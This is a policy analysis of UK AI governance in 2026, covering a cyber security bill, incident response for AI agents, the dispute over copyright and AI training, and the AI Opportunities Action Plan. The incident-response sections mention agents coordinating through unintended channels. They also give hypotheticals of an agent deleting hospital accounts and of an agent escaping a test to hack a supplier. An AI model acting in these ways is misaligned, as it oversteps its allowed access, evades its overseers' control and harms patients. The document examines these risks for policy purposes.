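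Leaving so much to ministers reduces Parliament's control. Before the AI clause appeared, peers had objected to a power in the bill that would let the secretary of state use regulations to change how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny the code of practice needs. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove that power, in response to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026).

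The timetable made scrutiny harder because the AI clause appeared in October 2026, four months after the bill's third reading in the Commons. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, MPs examined it in committee in February 2026, and the Commons completed both report stage and third reading on 16 June 2026.

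The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, so Smith was too pessimistic in expecting 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine the clause in either House. But when MPs consider Lords' amendments, they deal with them all together and do not take evidence from experts, as a bill committee can.

On 6 December the bill was not yet law, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes the next day. The new duties may not start immediately after royal assent.

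### Responding when AI agents cause harm

The government is also preparing for incidents that the law fails to prevent. In his September statement, Narayan announced that the Defence Investment Plan included £115 million for two programmes, one for biosecurity and one to build a team and tools for responding to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how the money would be divided. Computer Weekly compared the plan to creating AI first responders, as Rough notes.

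Five weeks later, on 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was "taking the first steps" towards the response capability. Officials from the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department were developing plans for government to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and help those affected. His statement did not name a head for the team, give a start date or announce any new legal powers for it.

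There is good reason to plan separately for agents. A major incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In one of the summer's cases, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Responders would need to know which model was involved, how many copies were running and who could switch them off. Often only the developer or the company running the agents would have that information, so a team without legal powers would depend on their cooperation.

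Narayan also announced an urgent extension of a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. In his speech that day, he said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The extension is probably the most useful part of the October package in the short term, because it needs neither a new law nor the agreement of an AI company.

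The government's plans for verification are much less advanced. Verification means checking a developer's claims about how it built, tested or ran a system. In principle, special chips might record how much computing power a company used to train a model, so that inspectors would not have to take its word. Ministers promised only to explore how British expertise could contribute.

### An AI agent in a hospital's IT supplier

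In June 2024 criminals hacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. An AI agent could cause similar disruption without any criminal intending it.

Suppose Calder, a medium-sized British company, manages staff accounts for six hospital trusts. It uses an AI agent, built on an American developer's model, to deal with routine problems. One night, while trying to clear a backlog of requests, the agent deletes thousands of accounts. The next morning, doctors cannot open patients' records, and the hospitals cancel operations.

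At present, Calder has no duty to report this under the 2018 cyber regulations, which do not cover managed service providers. The hospital trusts must report it within 72 hours if the disruption is serious enough. Losing access to patients' records may also be a personal data breach, which the trusts might have to report to the Information Commissioner.

Under the bill, more organisations would have to report:

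| Organisation | Duty to report a serious incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Calder | Yes, within 24 and then 72 hours | The Information Commissioner and the National Cyber Security Centre, then affected customers |
| Each hospital trust | Yes, if its own service is badly affected | The health regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| The American developer | No, unless a regulator has designated it as a critical supplier or new AI rules apply to it | Depends on the designation or the rules |

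A smaller version of Calder would escape these duties unless a regulator had designated it a critical supplier. To do that, the regulator would need to notice before the incident that six trusts depended on it. MPs in committee debated an amendment to address this kind of dependence by limiting how many customers a provider could serve in one sector, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026).

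The Information Commissioner could investigate Calder and demand its records. The health regulator could examine how the trusts had managed the risk of relying on Calder, and the National Cyber Security Centre could help restore the accounts. If lives were at risk, ministers might be able to use their national security powers to order Calder to disconnect the agent. The AI Security Institute could study the model, but it would need the developer's agreement for more access than an ordinary customer has.

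The AI clause could make the biggest difference to the developer. Calder's agent runs on the developer's model, so regulators might be able to treat the developer as a critical supplier. If Smith has described the clause correctly, officials could then inspect the company and require tests to find out why the agent deleted the accounts, but only after ministers had written the detailed rules.

Suppose instead that an agent unconnected to Calder escapes from a test in California, finds a weakness in Calder's network and deletes the accounts while trying to finish its task. Calder and the trusts would have the same reporting duties, but the agent's developer would not be a supplier to any of them. The developer might still count as a critical supplier if a British power company used one of its other models, but it is unclear whether rules about that supply could apply to an unrelated test in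 California.

If they could not, no British official could make the developer hand over the agent's logs, stop the test or warn other possible victims. Police could seek American help to get the logs if they suspected a crime, but that would be difficult if no person had meant the agent to hack anyone. Ministers could not stop the developer from releasing the same model the following week. In October, Narayan told AI companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no legal power to enforce this.

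*Alex Sobel's amendment*, a backbench proposal, would have given ministers a stronger emergency power, letting them shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. This would help most if the agent were running in a British data centre, since Britain would still need American cooperation to stop one running in California.

Calder might also take a long time to discover the incident, because an agent that copied records without deleting any accounts might leave no obvious sign. Its 24-hour deadline would start only when it became aware of the incident. Baker pointed out that it took months to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal. In Calder's case the developer could be the first to know, from its own logs of the test, but the bill's ordinary duties would not require it to tell Calder or the hospitals.

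## The copyright dispute and its effect on AI legislation

A company that copies books, music or photographs in Britain to train a commercial AI model generally needs the copyright owners' permission. Ministers proposed relaxing this rule in December 2024 and abandoned the proposal in March 2026 without choosing an alternative. Between those dates, the dispute held up a data bill for weeks and became linked to the planned law on frontier AI.

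### What the law says about training

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. Developers usually copy works when they collect text and images from the internet, and again when they clean and prepare the material for training. They need permission unless an exception applies. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two relevant exceptions, one for temporary copies and one for data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) in non-commercial research. A university team could use the second exception to study a million news articles, but OpenAI could not use it to train a model it sells.

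Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in the work. A model may therefore learn facts from a newspaper without infringing copyright. The legal difficulty is that the developer normally has to copy the articles first.

Whether copying is lawful depends on the law of the country where it happens. If a company copies a British novel onto servers in California, American law determines whether it needed the author's permission. American developers rely on "fair use", a defence that courts assess case by case. The UK government's report counted more than 70 copyright cases there. Training abroad can still be unlawful. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that Ross, which had built an AI legal research tool, lost on fair use.

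The European Union, Japan and Singapore all have copyright exceptions that can cover commercial AI training. Britain's stricter rule therefore gives developers a reason to train their models abroad, where the rule does not protect British authors.

### The four options

The government consulted on changing the law from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It set out four options:

| Option | What it would mean for commercial training in Britain |
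|---|---|
| No change | Developers need permission unless an existing exception applies |
| Stronger copyright | Developers need a licence in all cases |
| Broad exception | Developers can copy works for data mining without permission |
| Exception with an opt-out | Developers can copy works unless the owner has objected, and must be more open about what they use |

Ministers preferred the opt-out, which resembled the European Union's rule. AI developers now have to ask a photographer for permission, but under the opt-out the photographer would have had to object in advance. That is hard when other people have posted the same photograph on hundreds of websites.

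The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most rejected the opt-out. In the online survey, 88% of respondents wanted licences in all cases and only 3% backed the opt-out, which ministers preferred. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion, since most responses came from creators and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated.

Few AI companies supported the opt-out either, although ministers had offered it as a compromise. Creators thought it took away their control, while OpenAI thought it gave them too much. The company told the consultation that if owners could object easily and collectively, most copyrighted data might become unavailable, leaving only the richest companies able to gather enough.

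### How the Lords held up the data bill

Peers acted before the government gave its answer. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, raised copyright through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already in the Lords and dealt with subjects such as digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes. In January 2025 the Lords voted by 145 to 126 for her amendments, which would have required developers serving British users to follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models, and to disclose what they had copied. MPs removed the amendments in committee.

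Kidron returned with a narrower demand that developers tell copyright owners which works they had used, because an author who does not know whether a company has copied her book cannot sue or negotiate a fee. Peers voted for her proposal by 272 to 125 on 12 May.

When the two Houses disagree about a bill, they send it back and forth until one gives way. The Commons rejected Kidron's amendment two days later on the ground that it would cost public money, a reason the Lords do not normally challenge. She rewrote it, and peers defeated the government again on 19 May, 2 June and 4 June. The Parliament Acts allow the Commons to override the Lords in some circumstances, but ministers couldn't use them because this bill had started in the Lords, so they had to persuade peers or risk losing it.

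The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law eight days later. It did not require AI companies to disclose anything, so creators gained no new way to find out who had copied their work. But Kidron had forced the government to publish, within nine months, an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes the report as part of a compromise over transparency.

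### What ministers concluded in 2026

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026. It no longer preferred the opt-out and would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would help both the economy and creators. It promised to gather more evidence and consider other approaches.

The economic case for an exception had proved weak. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave only illustrative figures for the likely costs and benefits. In the main report, ministers admitted that they did not know how far reform would attract investment in AI development. Developers can already train models in the countries with the most permissive laws, so Britain might weaken creators' rights and still not attract that training.

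Ministers were more definite on some smaller points. They decided not to intervene in the licensing market, where developers and copyright owners were already making deals. They agreed that greater transparency would help creators assert their rights, but proposed to develop best practice with industry before considering legislation. They also proposed ending the separate copyright protection for computer-generated works with no human author, and said they would explore new protection against digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice.

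Guy Black, a Conservative peer and deputy chairman of the Telegraph's publisher, told the Lords in June that publishers needed to know who operated the "crawlers", programs that collect material from websites, and what the operators wanted the material for. According to Hansard, he complained that even this modest step had been "kicked into the long grass".

Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data, had more than 10,000 signatures when the government replied in August, again offering a review of best practice.

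The closure of DSIT then made it harder to tell who was in charge. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when a consultation on digital replicas, which ministers had planned for the summer, would begin. She was still waiting for the review of how creators can control their work online, which was supposed to cover transparency.

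In December 2026 the copyright rule on AI training was the same as when Labour took office. A commercial developer generally needed a licence to copy protected works in Britain, and did not have to publish a list of what it had copied.

### What the Getty case settled

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, saying the company had taken millions of its images without consent to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The case could have tested whether such training infringes British copyright, but Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

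Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion produced, after Stability blocked the prompts that had generated the disputed examples. A claim about copying from Getty's database ended along with the other two.

The remaining copyright claim concerned imports. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that the finished model did not store any of its photographs.

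In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be one, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip that briefly held a copied computer game was an infringing copy for as long as the game was on it. Stable Diffusion's weights had changed in response to Getty's photographs but, on the facts both sides accepted, had never contained them.

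Getty succeeded on a small part of its trade mark claim, because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty watermarks. But according to Popple and Acton (2026), it had to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, including almost £4.4 million on account. Few individual photographers could risk having to pay costs on that scale.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the case then reached the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A victory for Getty could have large consequences. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* said a win at trial might have allowed copyright owners to seek a ban on distributing AI tools in Britain that were trained on their works, even if the training took place abroad.

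Even then, the rule might not apply to the best-known chatbots. The judge found that downloading Stable Diffusion's weights to a British computer counted as importing the model, but using it through a website did not, because the model stayed on servers abroad. Popple and Acton point out that developers could therefore avoid the effect of a Getty victory by hosting their models overseas. The rule would most affect open-weight models, which people download, and perhaps companies that move their weights to British data centres.

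The appeal also leaves two basic questions open. One is whether commercial training in Britain on unlicensed works infringes copyright or might be covered by an exception. The other is whether a model that has memorised a work well enough to reproduce it contains a copy. A Munich court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. Getty did not allege this about its photographs, so the English judge did not have to decide it.

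### Narayan's claim that Britain already has a ban

Asked about superintelligence at Labour's conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had in effect already banned it. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" there.

John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Buyers said a developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. Licensing enough text is difficult and expensive, but legal. A developer that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

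This matters for safety because copyright owners would decide whether to enforce the supposed ban. A publisher wants payment or control over its books and has no particular reason to care whether a model can hack into a power station. If the developer offered enough money, the publisher would license its books and the model would be just as dangerous.

The Getty judgment weakens the claim further. A company could do the initial training, which needs the most text, in America and then bring the weights to London. On Smith's reasoning, it would not be importing an infringing copy as long as the model had never stored the works. Its British staff could then train the model further on material the company owned, for example by having it practise computer tasks. According to the UK government's report, training in Britain is often further training of an existing model.

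Narayan had a better point about the practical obstacles. *Permission to learn*, a paper from Onward, a think tank that wants looser copyright rules, argues that legal uncertainty drives developers abroad. It adds that industrial electricity costs more in Britain than in any other developed country and that planning rules hold back data centres.

But these obstacles may not last. DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty* reports that Cosine trained a model called Lumen Sovereign entirely in Britain, using the Isambard-AI supercomputer. This shows that substantial training is possible in Britain, though being "positioned as" the country's first sovereign frontier model does not prove that it matches the best American systems. The government is also trying to remove one of the two barriers Narayan was relying on by getting more data centres built. Its original opt-out plan would have removed much of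 the other.

Even a complete ban on building frontier models in Britain would not solve most of the problem Labour promised to address, because nearly all the developers are abroad and sell to British customers from there.

### How far copyright held up the AI bill

The copyright dispute had a clear effect on AI legislation in June 2025, when the Guardian reported plans for a comprehensive bill covering both safety and copyright. Peers were still refusing to pass the data bill without a transparency rule, and promising to deal with copyright in a later AI law gave ministers a way to ask them to give way. The dispute does not explain why ministers had earlier missed their first target of publishing a frontier AI bill before Christmas 2024, because the copyright consultation had only just opened.

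Including copyright in the new bill also tied the frontier rules to a slower timetable. The government had until March 2026 to publish its copyright report, and could hardly settle the copyright half of the bill before then. The report proposed no immediate reform, and ministers went into the 2026 King's Speech without an agreed policy for that half.

The government could still have gone back to a short bill on frontier models, since a duty to report dangerous incidents does not depend on who owns the training data. It chose not to, and by December Jonathan Reynolds was defending the lack of a testing law by warning about access to American models. The copyright dispute therefore helps to explain the year's delay after June 2025 better than it explains the government's position since.

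The copyright dispute could still make an AI bill harder to pass. Kidron attached the issue to a bill about digital identity and underground infrastructure, and an AI bill would be a much more obvious place for it. No minister has publicly given this as a reason for delay, but anyone planning the parliamentary timetable would have to expect another fight over transparency. Ministers could reduce that risk by settling the disclosure rule first, in a separate bill.

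## What the AI Opportunities Action Plan set out to do and what it has delivered

The AI Opportunities Action Plan makes 50 recommendations for giving Britain more of the computing power, data and skills that AI needs and getting more people to use it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the Labour government, which published it on 13 January 2025. A year later ministers reported that they had met 38 of the 50. By then researchers had a much larger public supercomputer and the NHS was using AI on a third of its chest X-rays, but most of the promised private investment in data centres had not yet been made.

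### What ministers agreed to

Ministers commissioned Clifford within days of the 2024 election. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has three parts:

- lay the foundations, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and suitable regulation
- get public services and businesses to use AI
- build up British AI companies, so that the country has a stake in the most advanced systems

In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of the recommendations in full. They partially agreed to two, on licensing a collection of British media for AI training and on using the immigration system to attract graduates of the world's best AI courses. They left the remaining one, on relaxing copyright for data mining, to the consultation that ended without reform in March 2026.

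When the government answered "agree" to a recommendation, it sometimes promised only to look into it. Clifford wanted the government to identify at least five valuable public datasets quickly, and DSIT agreed to "explore how it will take forward this recommendation". On buying AI for public services, it often agreed to "scope" the options.

The score of 38 comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published on 29 January. It is hard to interpret because a department can appoint an adviser or publish a plan much sooner than it can build a supercomputer. The government is also assessing its own progress. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, Downing Street data scientists built the public dashboard that tracks the 50 actions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that ministers had met only half of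 the recommendations on regulation. DSIT's response had also repeated the promise to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body, but ministers had still not done so a year later.

Clifford's interests have also drawn criticism. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) states that he held investments in nearly 500 technology companies when the government appointed him, and that nobody had published a plan for managing the conflicts of interest. In August 2026 Anthropic hired him to lobby government while he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. He later resigned from the agency. This makes it harder for ministers to answer people who think the plan suits the industry too well, though it doesn't prove that his recommendations were bad.

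### Public computing power

Universities and start-ups can rarely afford the chips they need to train large AI models. The AI Research Resource gives them free time on public supercomputers. Clifford recommended expanding it at least twentyfold by 2030, and the government has committed £2 billion to increasing computing capacity.

The main machine so far is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which Sunak's government commissioned and Labour launched in July 2025. Ministers said in an infographic accompanying the UK government's 2026 progress report, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, that computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.

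The 2030 target of 420 exaFLOPs is twenty times the 21 reached after that tenfold rise, so the rise doesn't count towards it, and almost all of the expansion was still to come in January 2026. Ministers planned to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold by that spring, but this would add at most 10 exaFLOPs, because the whole national resource had only 2 before Isambard-AI. The rest has to come from larger projects, such as the £750 million national supercomputer in Edinburgh and up to £250 million of cloud computing.

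Even with 420 exaFLOPs, the government would not be trying to match the biggest AI companies. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in January 2026 that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres. The public machines are more useful for specialised research. The University of Cambridge, for example, has used an allocation for MACE, a model that simulates materials atom by atom.

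### What a site gains from becoming an AI Growth Zone

Most of the new computing power in the plan would be private. An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government helps companies build data centres faster, mainly by getting them electricity and planning permission.

Electricity is the bigger obstacle. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that customers had connection offers for 125 gigawatts of demand in June 2025, up from 41 gigawatts in November 2024. Data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the June total, well above Great Britain's peak winter demand. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers can hold a place in the queue without firm plans.

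DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) describes two ways for a zone to bypass the grid connection queue. A zone gets priority for capacity freed when another project drops out, and the network can reserve capacity for it at a particular connection point. DSIT was also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations. It estimated that its reforms together could bring power to a site up to five years sooner. However, capacity reserved for a data centre is not available to a nearby factory or housing estate.

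To shorten the queue for grid connections, the energy regulator Ofgem proposed in July 2026 that large data centre projects pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. A 500-megawatt project would have to put down between £119 million and £356 million, and would lose the money if it left the queue early.

Some zones would also get cheaper electricity from April 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary legislation. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Scottish wind farms sometimes produce more power than the lines can carry south, and the electricity system then pays them to switch off. A data centre nearby can use some of that power, and the discount is meant to pass on the resulting saving.

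DSIT says this will cost other billpayers nothing. That is true only if the savings are at least as large as the discount, and a data centre also draws power on still days, when there is no surplus wind to use. DSIT plans to review the scheme in 2030.

The planning changes apply mainly to England. The government proposed telling councils to give significant weight to AI Growth Zones, and set aside £4.5 million for specialists to help councils assess applications. Ministers can also take over a decision from a council. Scotland and Wales run their own planning systems, so the government can only work with the devolved administrations there.

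In return, the area gets up to £5 million to spend on local AI adoption, research and start-ups. English councils can keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, for 25 years. DSIT expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

### What exists in the five zones

The government had designated five zones by January 2026.

| Zone | Announced | Main sites | Stage reported |
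|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire | January 2025 | Culham, headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority | Plan for 100 megawatts, rising to 500, with a private partner |
| North East | September 2025 | Blyth and Cobalt Park | Existing data centres at Cobalt Park; Blyth campus due to open in 2028 |
| North Wales | November 2025 | Anglesey and Gwynedd | Designated; planned near new small nuclear reactors |
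| South Wales | November 2025 | Newport to Bridgend | First commercial commitment to take capacity |
| Lanarkshire | January 2026 | North Lanarkshire | Finance secured and building under way |

Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* judged delivery uneven, while accepting that the programme was at an early stage. The government's headline figures, it found, mostly describe commitments and forecasts. They also measure different things, and some of them overlap:

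| Figure | What it covers | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| £68 billion | Investment since January 2025 | Pledges |
| £28.2 billion | The five zones | Mostly commitments and forecasts |
| £20 billion | Further investment in the North East | An estimate of what it would take to use the site's electricity supply |
| £10 billion | Blackstone's site at Blyth | A company's commitment |
| £300 million | Two data centres in Lanarkshire | Finance secured |

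The £20 billion is the weakest of these. The North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* described it as potential investment from future partners. DSIT later explained how it had reached the figure, in response to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. Ministers do not seem to have counted all of it in their £28.2 billion total, since Blackstone's £10 billion and the £8 billion promised for Lanarkshire already make up £18 billion of that.

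It is also unclear how much the North East zone has added. According to EuropeanPowell, ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone, though it may still help them get cheaper power.

Lanarkshire has the best evidence of progress. In August 2026 the developer, DataVita, obtained £300 million to expand one data centre and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). DataVita's managing director said work was well advanced on site and "every megawatt is contracted". The £300 million is still less than 4% of the £8 billion promised for the zone.

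A month earlier, Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) summarised a Guardian investigation into a Scottish scheme with the same value as the zone. The Guardian concluded that the scheme's plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site had been misrepresented. Both accounts could be right, because a developer can have enough electricity for its first buildings but not for the rest.

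Lanarkshire relies more on public money than ministers have suggested the programme does. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that almost none of the zones' finance was public, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Six weeks later the state-owned National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of the £300 million. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if DataVita repays its loans, but they carry much of the risk that it won't.

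Outside the zones, Microsoft had promised to fund a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips at a £2 billion data centre that the British company Nscale planned in Loughton, Essex. The site was due to get power by the end of 2026, but in October Ingham reported that the connection would not come until the 2030s and that Microsoft had pulled out. Nscale says it still intends to build there and is looking for other sources of power.

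### Who gets the jobs and who bears the costs

Ministers expect the zones to create more than 15,000 jobs. EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT took its estimate of 5,000 jobs for the North East from the data centres' developer, used it again for South Wales and scaled it down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales. Data centres vary too much in size and purpose for one site's estimate to be reliably applied to another, and the developer had an obvious interest in a high number.

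Few of the jobs would be permanent jobs at the data centres. A minister said the North East zone would directly create 1,600 jobs, 1,200 of them in construction, which leaves 400 people to run the sites. Dods also gives a figure of 400 permanent jobs for a single £10 billion campus in Northumberland, or one for every £25 million invested. Most of the remaining jobs would have to come from suppliers and other companies attracted to the area. Dods reports that when the government was asked for a breakdown of its forecasts, it said it had made no specific assumptions about what these indirect jobs would be or where.

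The results of past schemes are not very encouraging. Enterprise zones offer businesses tax and planning advantages, but a review cited by Dods found mixed evidence that they benefit local residents.

Residents may also face pressure on water supplies. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, found that the government had not released a national assessment of the programme's environmental and social effects almost two years after announcing it. The government's sustainability working group had met only once by July 2026. Without the assessment, ministers can't show that the data centres won't use too much water or raise emissions, though its absence doesn't prove that they will. Ministers have pointed to plans to put zones near low-carbon power, which would help with emissions more than with water.

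Spotlight on Corruption also found that 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas, and no environmental groups. Narayan had told MPs that mayors, councils and universities developed the bids. Both accounts may be true, since the campaigners counted meetings with ministers and the most senior officials, and a council could apply without such a meeting.

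The group wants a pause on new zones and data centres until there are strict rules for them, but the government has refused to slow down. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reported in November that the growth minister regarded them as "essential infrastructure". Ministers were, however, considering making data centres invest in nearby communities (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*).

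Another complaint is that much of the benefit goes to American companies. The crossbench peer Beeban Kidron argued that they were getting cut-price electricity, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, put this to Narayan. Narayan replied that 70% to 75% of a data centre's value is in its chips, which Britain cannot yet make at this level, and that British companies could not serve the NHS or the security services without data centres at home. He hoped Britain would make some of the chips itself in three to five years. The need for computing power is a good reason to build data centres, but ministers still have to decide how large a discount to give the owners and what to ask for in return.

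### The Sovereign AI Unit

Clifford's last recommendation was to create a unit that would work with private companies to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. Ministers said the unit would support "national champions at the frontier of AI". The resulting Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, and its chair is James Wise, a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital.

In its first year the unit mostly helped researchers. It gave out time on public supercomputers, expanded a fellowship scheme and provided £8 million for OpenBind, a project building a dataset for AI drug discovery. A larger phase, in which it would invest in British AI companies, was due to start in April 2026.

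The unit's £500 million is small by the standards of frontier AI companies. Blackstone has committed twenty times as much to one site in Northumberland. Narayan told MPs in July that the government was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model. It preferred fields in which he thought Britain was unusually strong, such as computer vision, mathematics, and drug and materials discovery. This is a sensible use of the money, although it gives Britain a stake in a narrower set of technologies than those that most worry the AI Security Institute.

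### Data and skills

The National Data Library is meant to make public sector data easier for researchers and companies to use. Hospital scans and weather records can both help train AI models, but different bodies hold them in different formats and under different rules. The library received over £100 million in the 2025 Spending Review. By January 2026 it had published guidelines on preparing government data for AI and begun asking researchers and companies which datasets they wanted.

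Health data has a separate and much better funded service. The government and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, committed up to £600 million to give researchers a single, secure point of access to health records. The service got its chair in November 2025 and its chief executive two months later. Ministers have also started a pilot with 12 museums, archives and other cultural bodies to license digitised collections, which is close to the British media dataset that Clifford proposed. So in its first year the plan produced several new data organisations but few datasets that a start-up could use.

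The government wants to teach 10 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, to use AI by 2030. By January 2026 it and its industry partners had delivered over a million free courses, though some people may have taken several. Even if each course had gone to a different worker, the programme would need to reach more than two million people a year from then on. Finishing a short course also doesn't show that someone can use AI well at work.

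The government also pays for more advanced training. Its £187 million TechFirst programme includes undergraduate scholarships, starting with up to 350 students in 2026, and the Spärck scholarships pay for master's degrees at nine universities. Ministers accept that training is less consistent at local level. When an MP asked in July how places outside the big cities would get the skills they needed, Byrne said Skills England, the government's skills agency, had told his committee that the support was not yet in place.

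### AI in public services

Clifford advised public services to "scan, pilot, scale", meaning to look for promising tools, try them out and spread those that work. The NHS is the best example of scaling. Hospitals had used AI on 2.4 million chest X-rays by January 2026, with help from a dedicated fund.

Other tools were at earlier stages:

| Tool | Purpose | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
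| Minute | Writes up meetings | 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities |
| Extract | Turns planning documents into usable data | Due to reach all councils by spring 2026 |
| Planning assistant | Halves the time for simple applications | Out to tender; national use planned for 2027 |
| AI tutors | One-to-one help for up to 450,000 poorer pupils | School trials announced |

These figures measure how much public bodies use AI, not whether services have improved. For chest X-rays, the useful evidence would be how much sooner patients with cancer start treatment and how many healthy people have unnecessary tests because of the software.

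Before Labour took office, the National Audit Office (NAO) found that the government's draft plan for AI in the public sector did not yet cover who was responsible for delivery, how to pay for it or how to measure performance. The Action Plan improved on that by giving each recommendation a deadline and usually a named department. But Gareth Davies, the head of the NAO, was still pressing the government on costs in 2026. Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026) reports that he thought public services would struggle to win confidence unless they could show that technology produced better results for citizens.

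### Getting businesses to use AI

Ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7. They have appointed an AI champion for each of eight industries and plan to expand BridgeAI, which gives companies advice and funding. The progress report did not compare Britain with the other six countries, so readers cannot tell from it whether the policy is working. The trade body techUK welcomed the update, but titled its response *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026).

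Blair McDougall, then the small business minister, gave MPs a more practical account of why adoption was shallow. An earlier scheme, Help to Grow, had offered small companies discounts on software, but many did not take them up because they had no help choosing and installing it. Companies also feared being locked into a product. McDougall wanted suppliers to make their products work together, and hoped to have a clearer guide to the available help by the end of the summer. These changes would probably help a shop owner who wants AI to manage stock more than a new data centre in Lanarkshire would.

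### Relaxing rules in the AI Growth Lab

Some businesses cannot use AI as they would like because the law assumes a person is doing the work. The AI Growth Lab would be a "sandbox" where they could try a product under a regulator's supervision, with particular rules relaxed for the trial. Unlike most existing sandboxes, it would cover the whole economy.

For example, a company might want to run a cargo boat without a crew, but the safety rules require a captain on board. The regulator could let the boat sail in one harbour for six months, on condition that someone on shore can stop it, and collect data on near misses. If the trial went well, ministers would have evidence for changing the rule.

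Some regulators already run sandboxes. The Financial Conduct Authority set one up with Nvidia that gives companies data, technical help and regulatory support, and the medicines regulator is testing AI assistants for doctors. But regulators generally cannot waive requirements in an Act of Parliament, so a lab that relaxes such requirements needs new legal powers. By January 2026 the government had asked for evidence on the idea. In July McDougall told MPs that the government was bringing forward a Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill with sandbox powers, and that he expected AI to feature heavily in their use.

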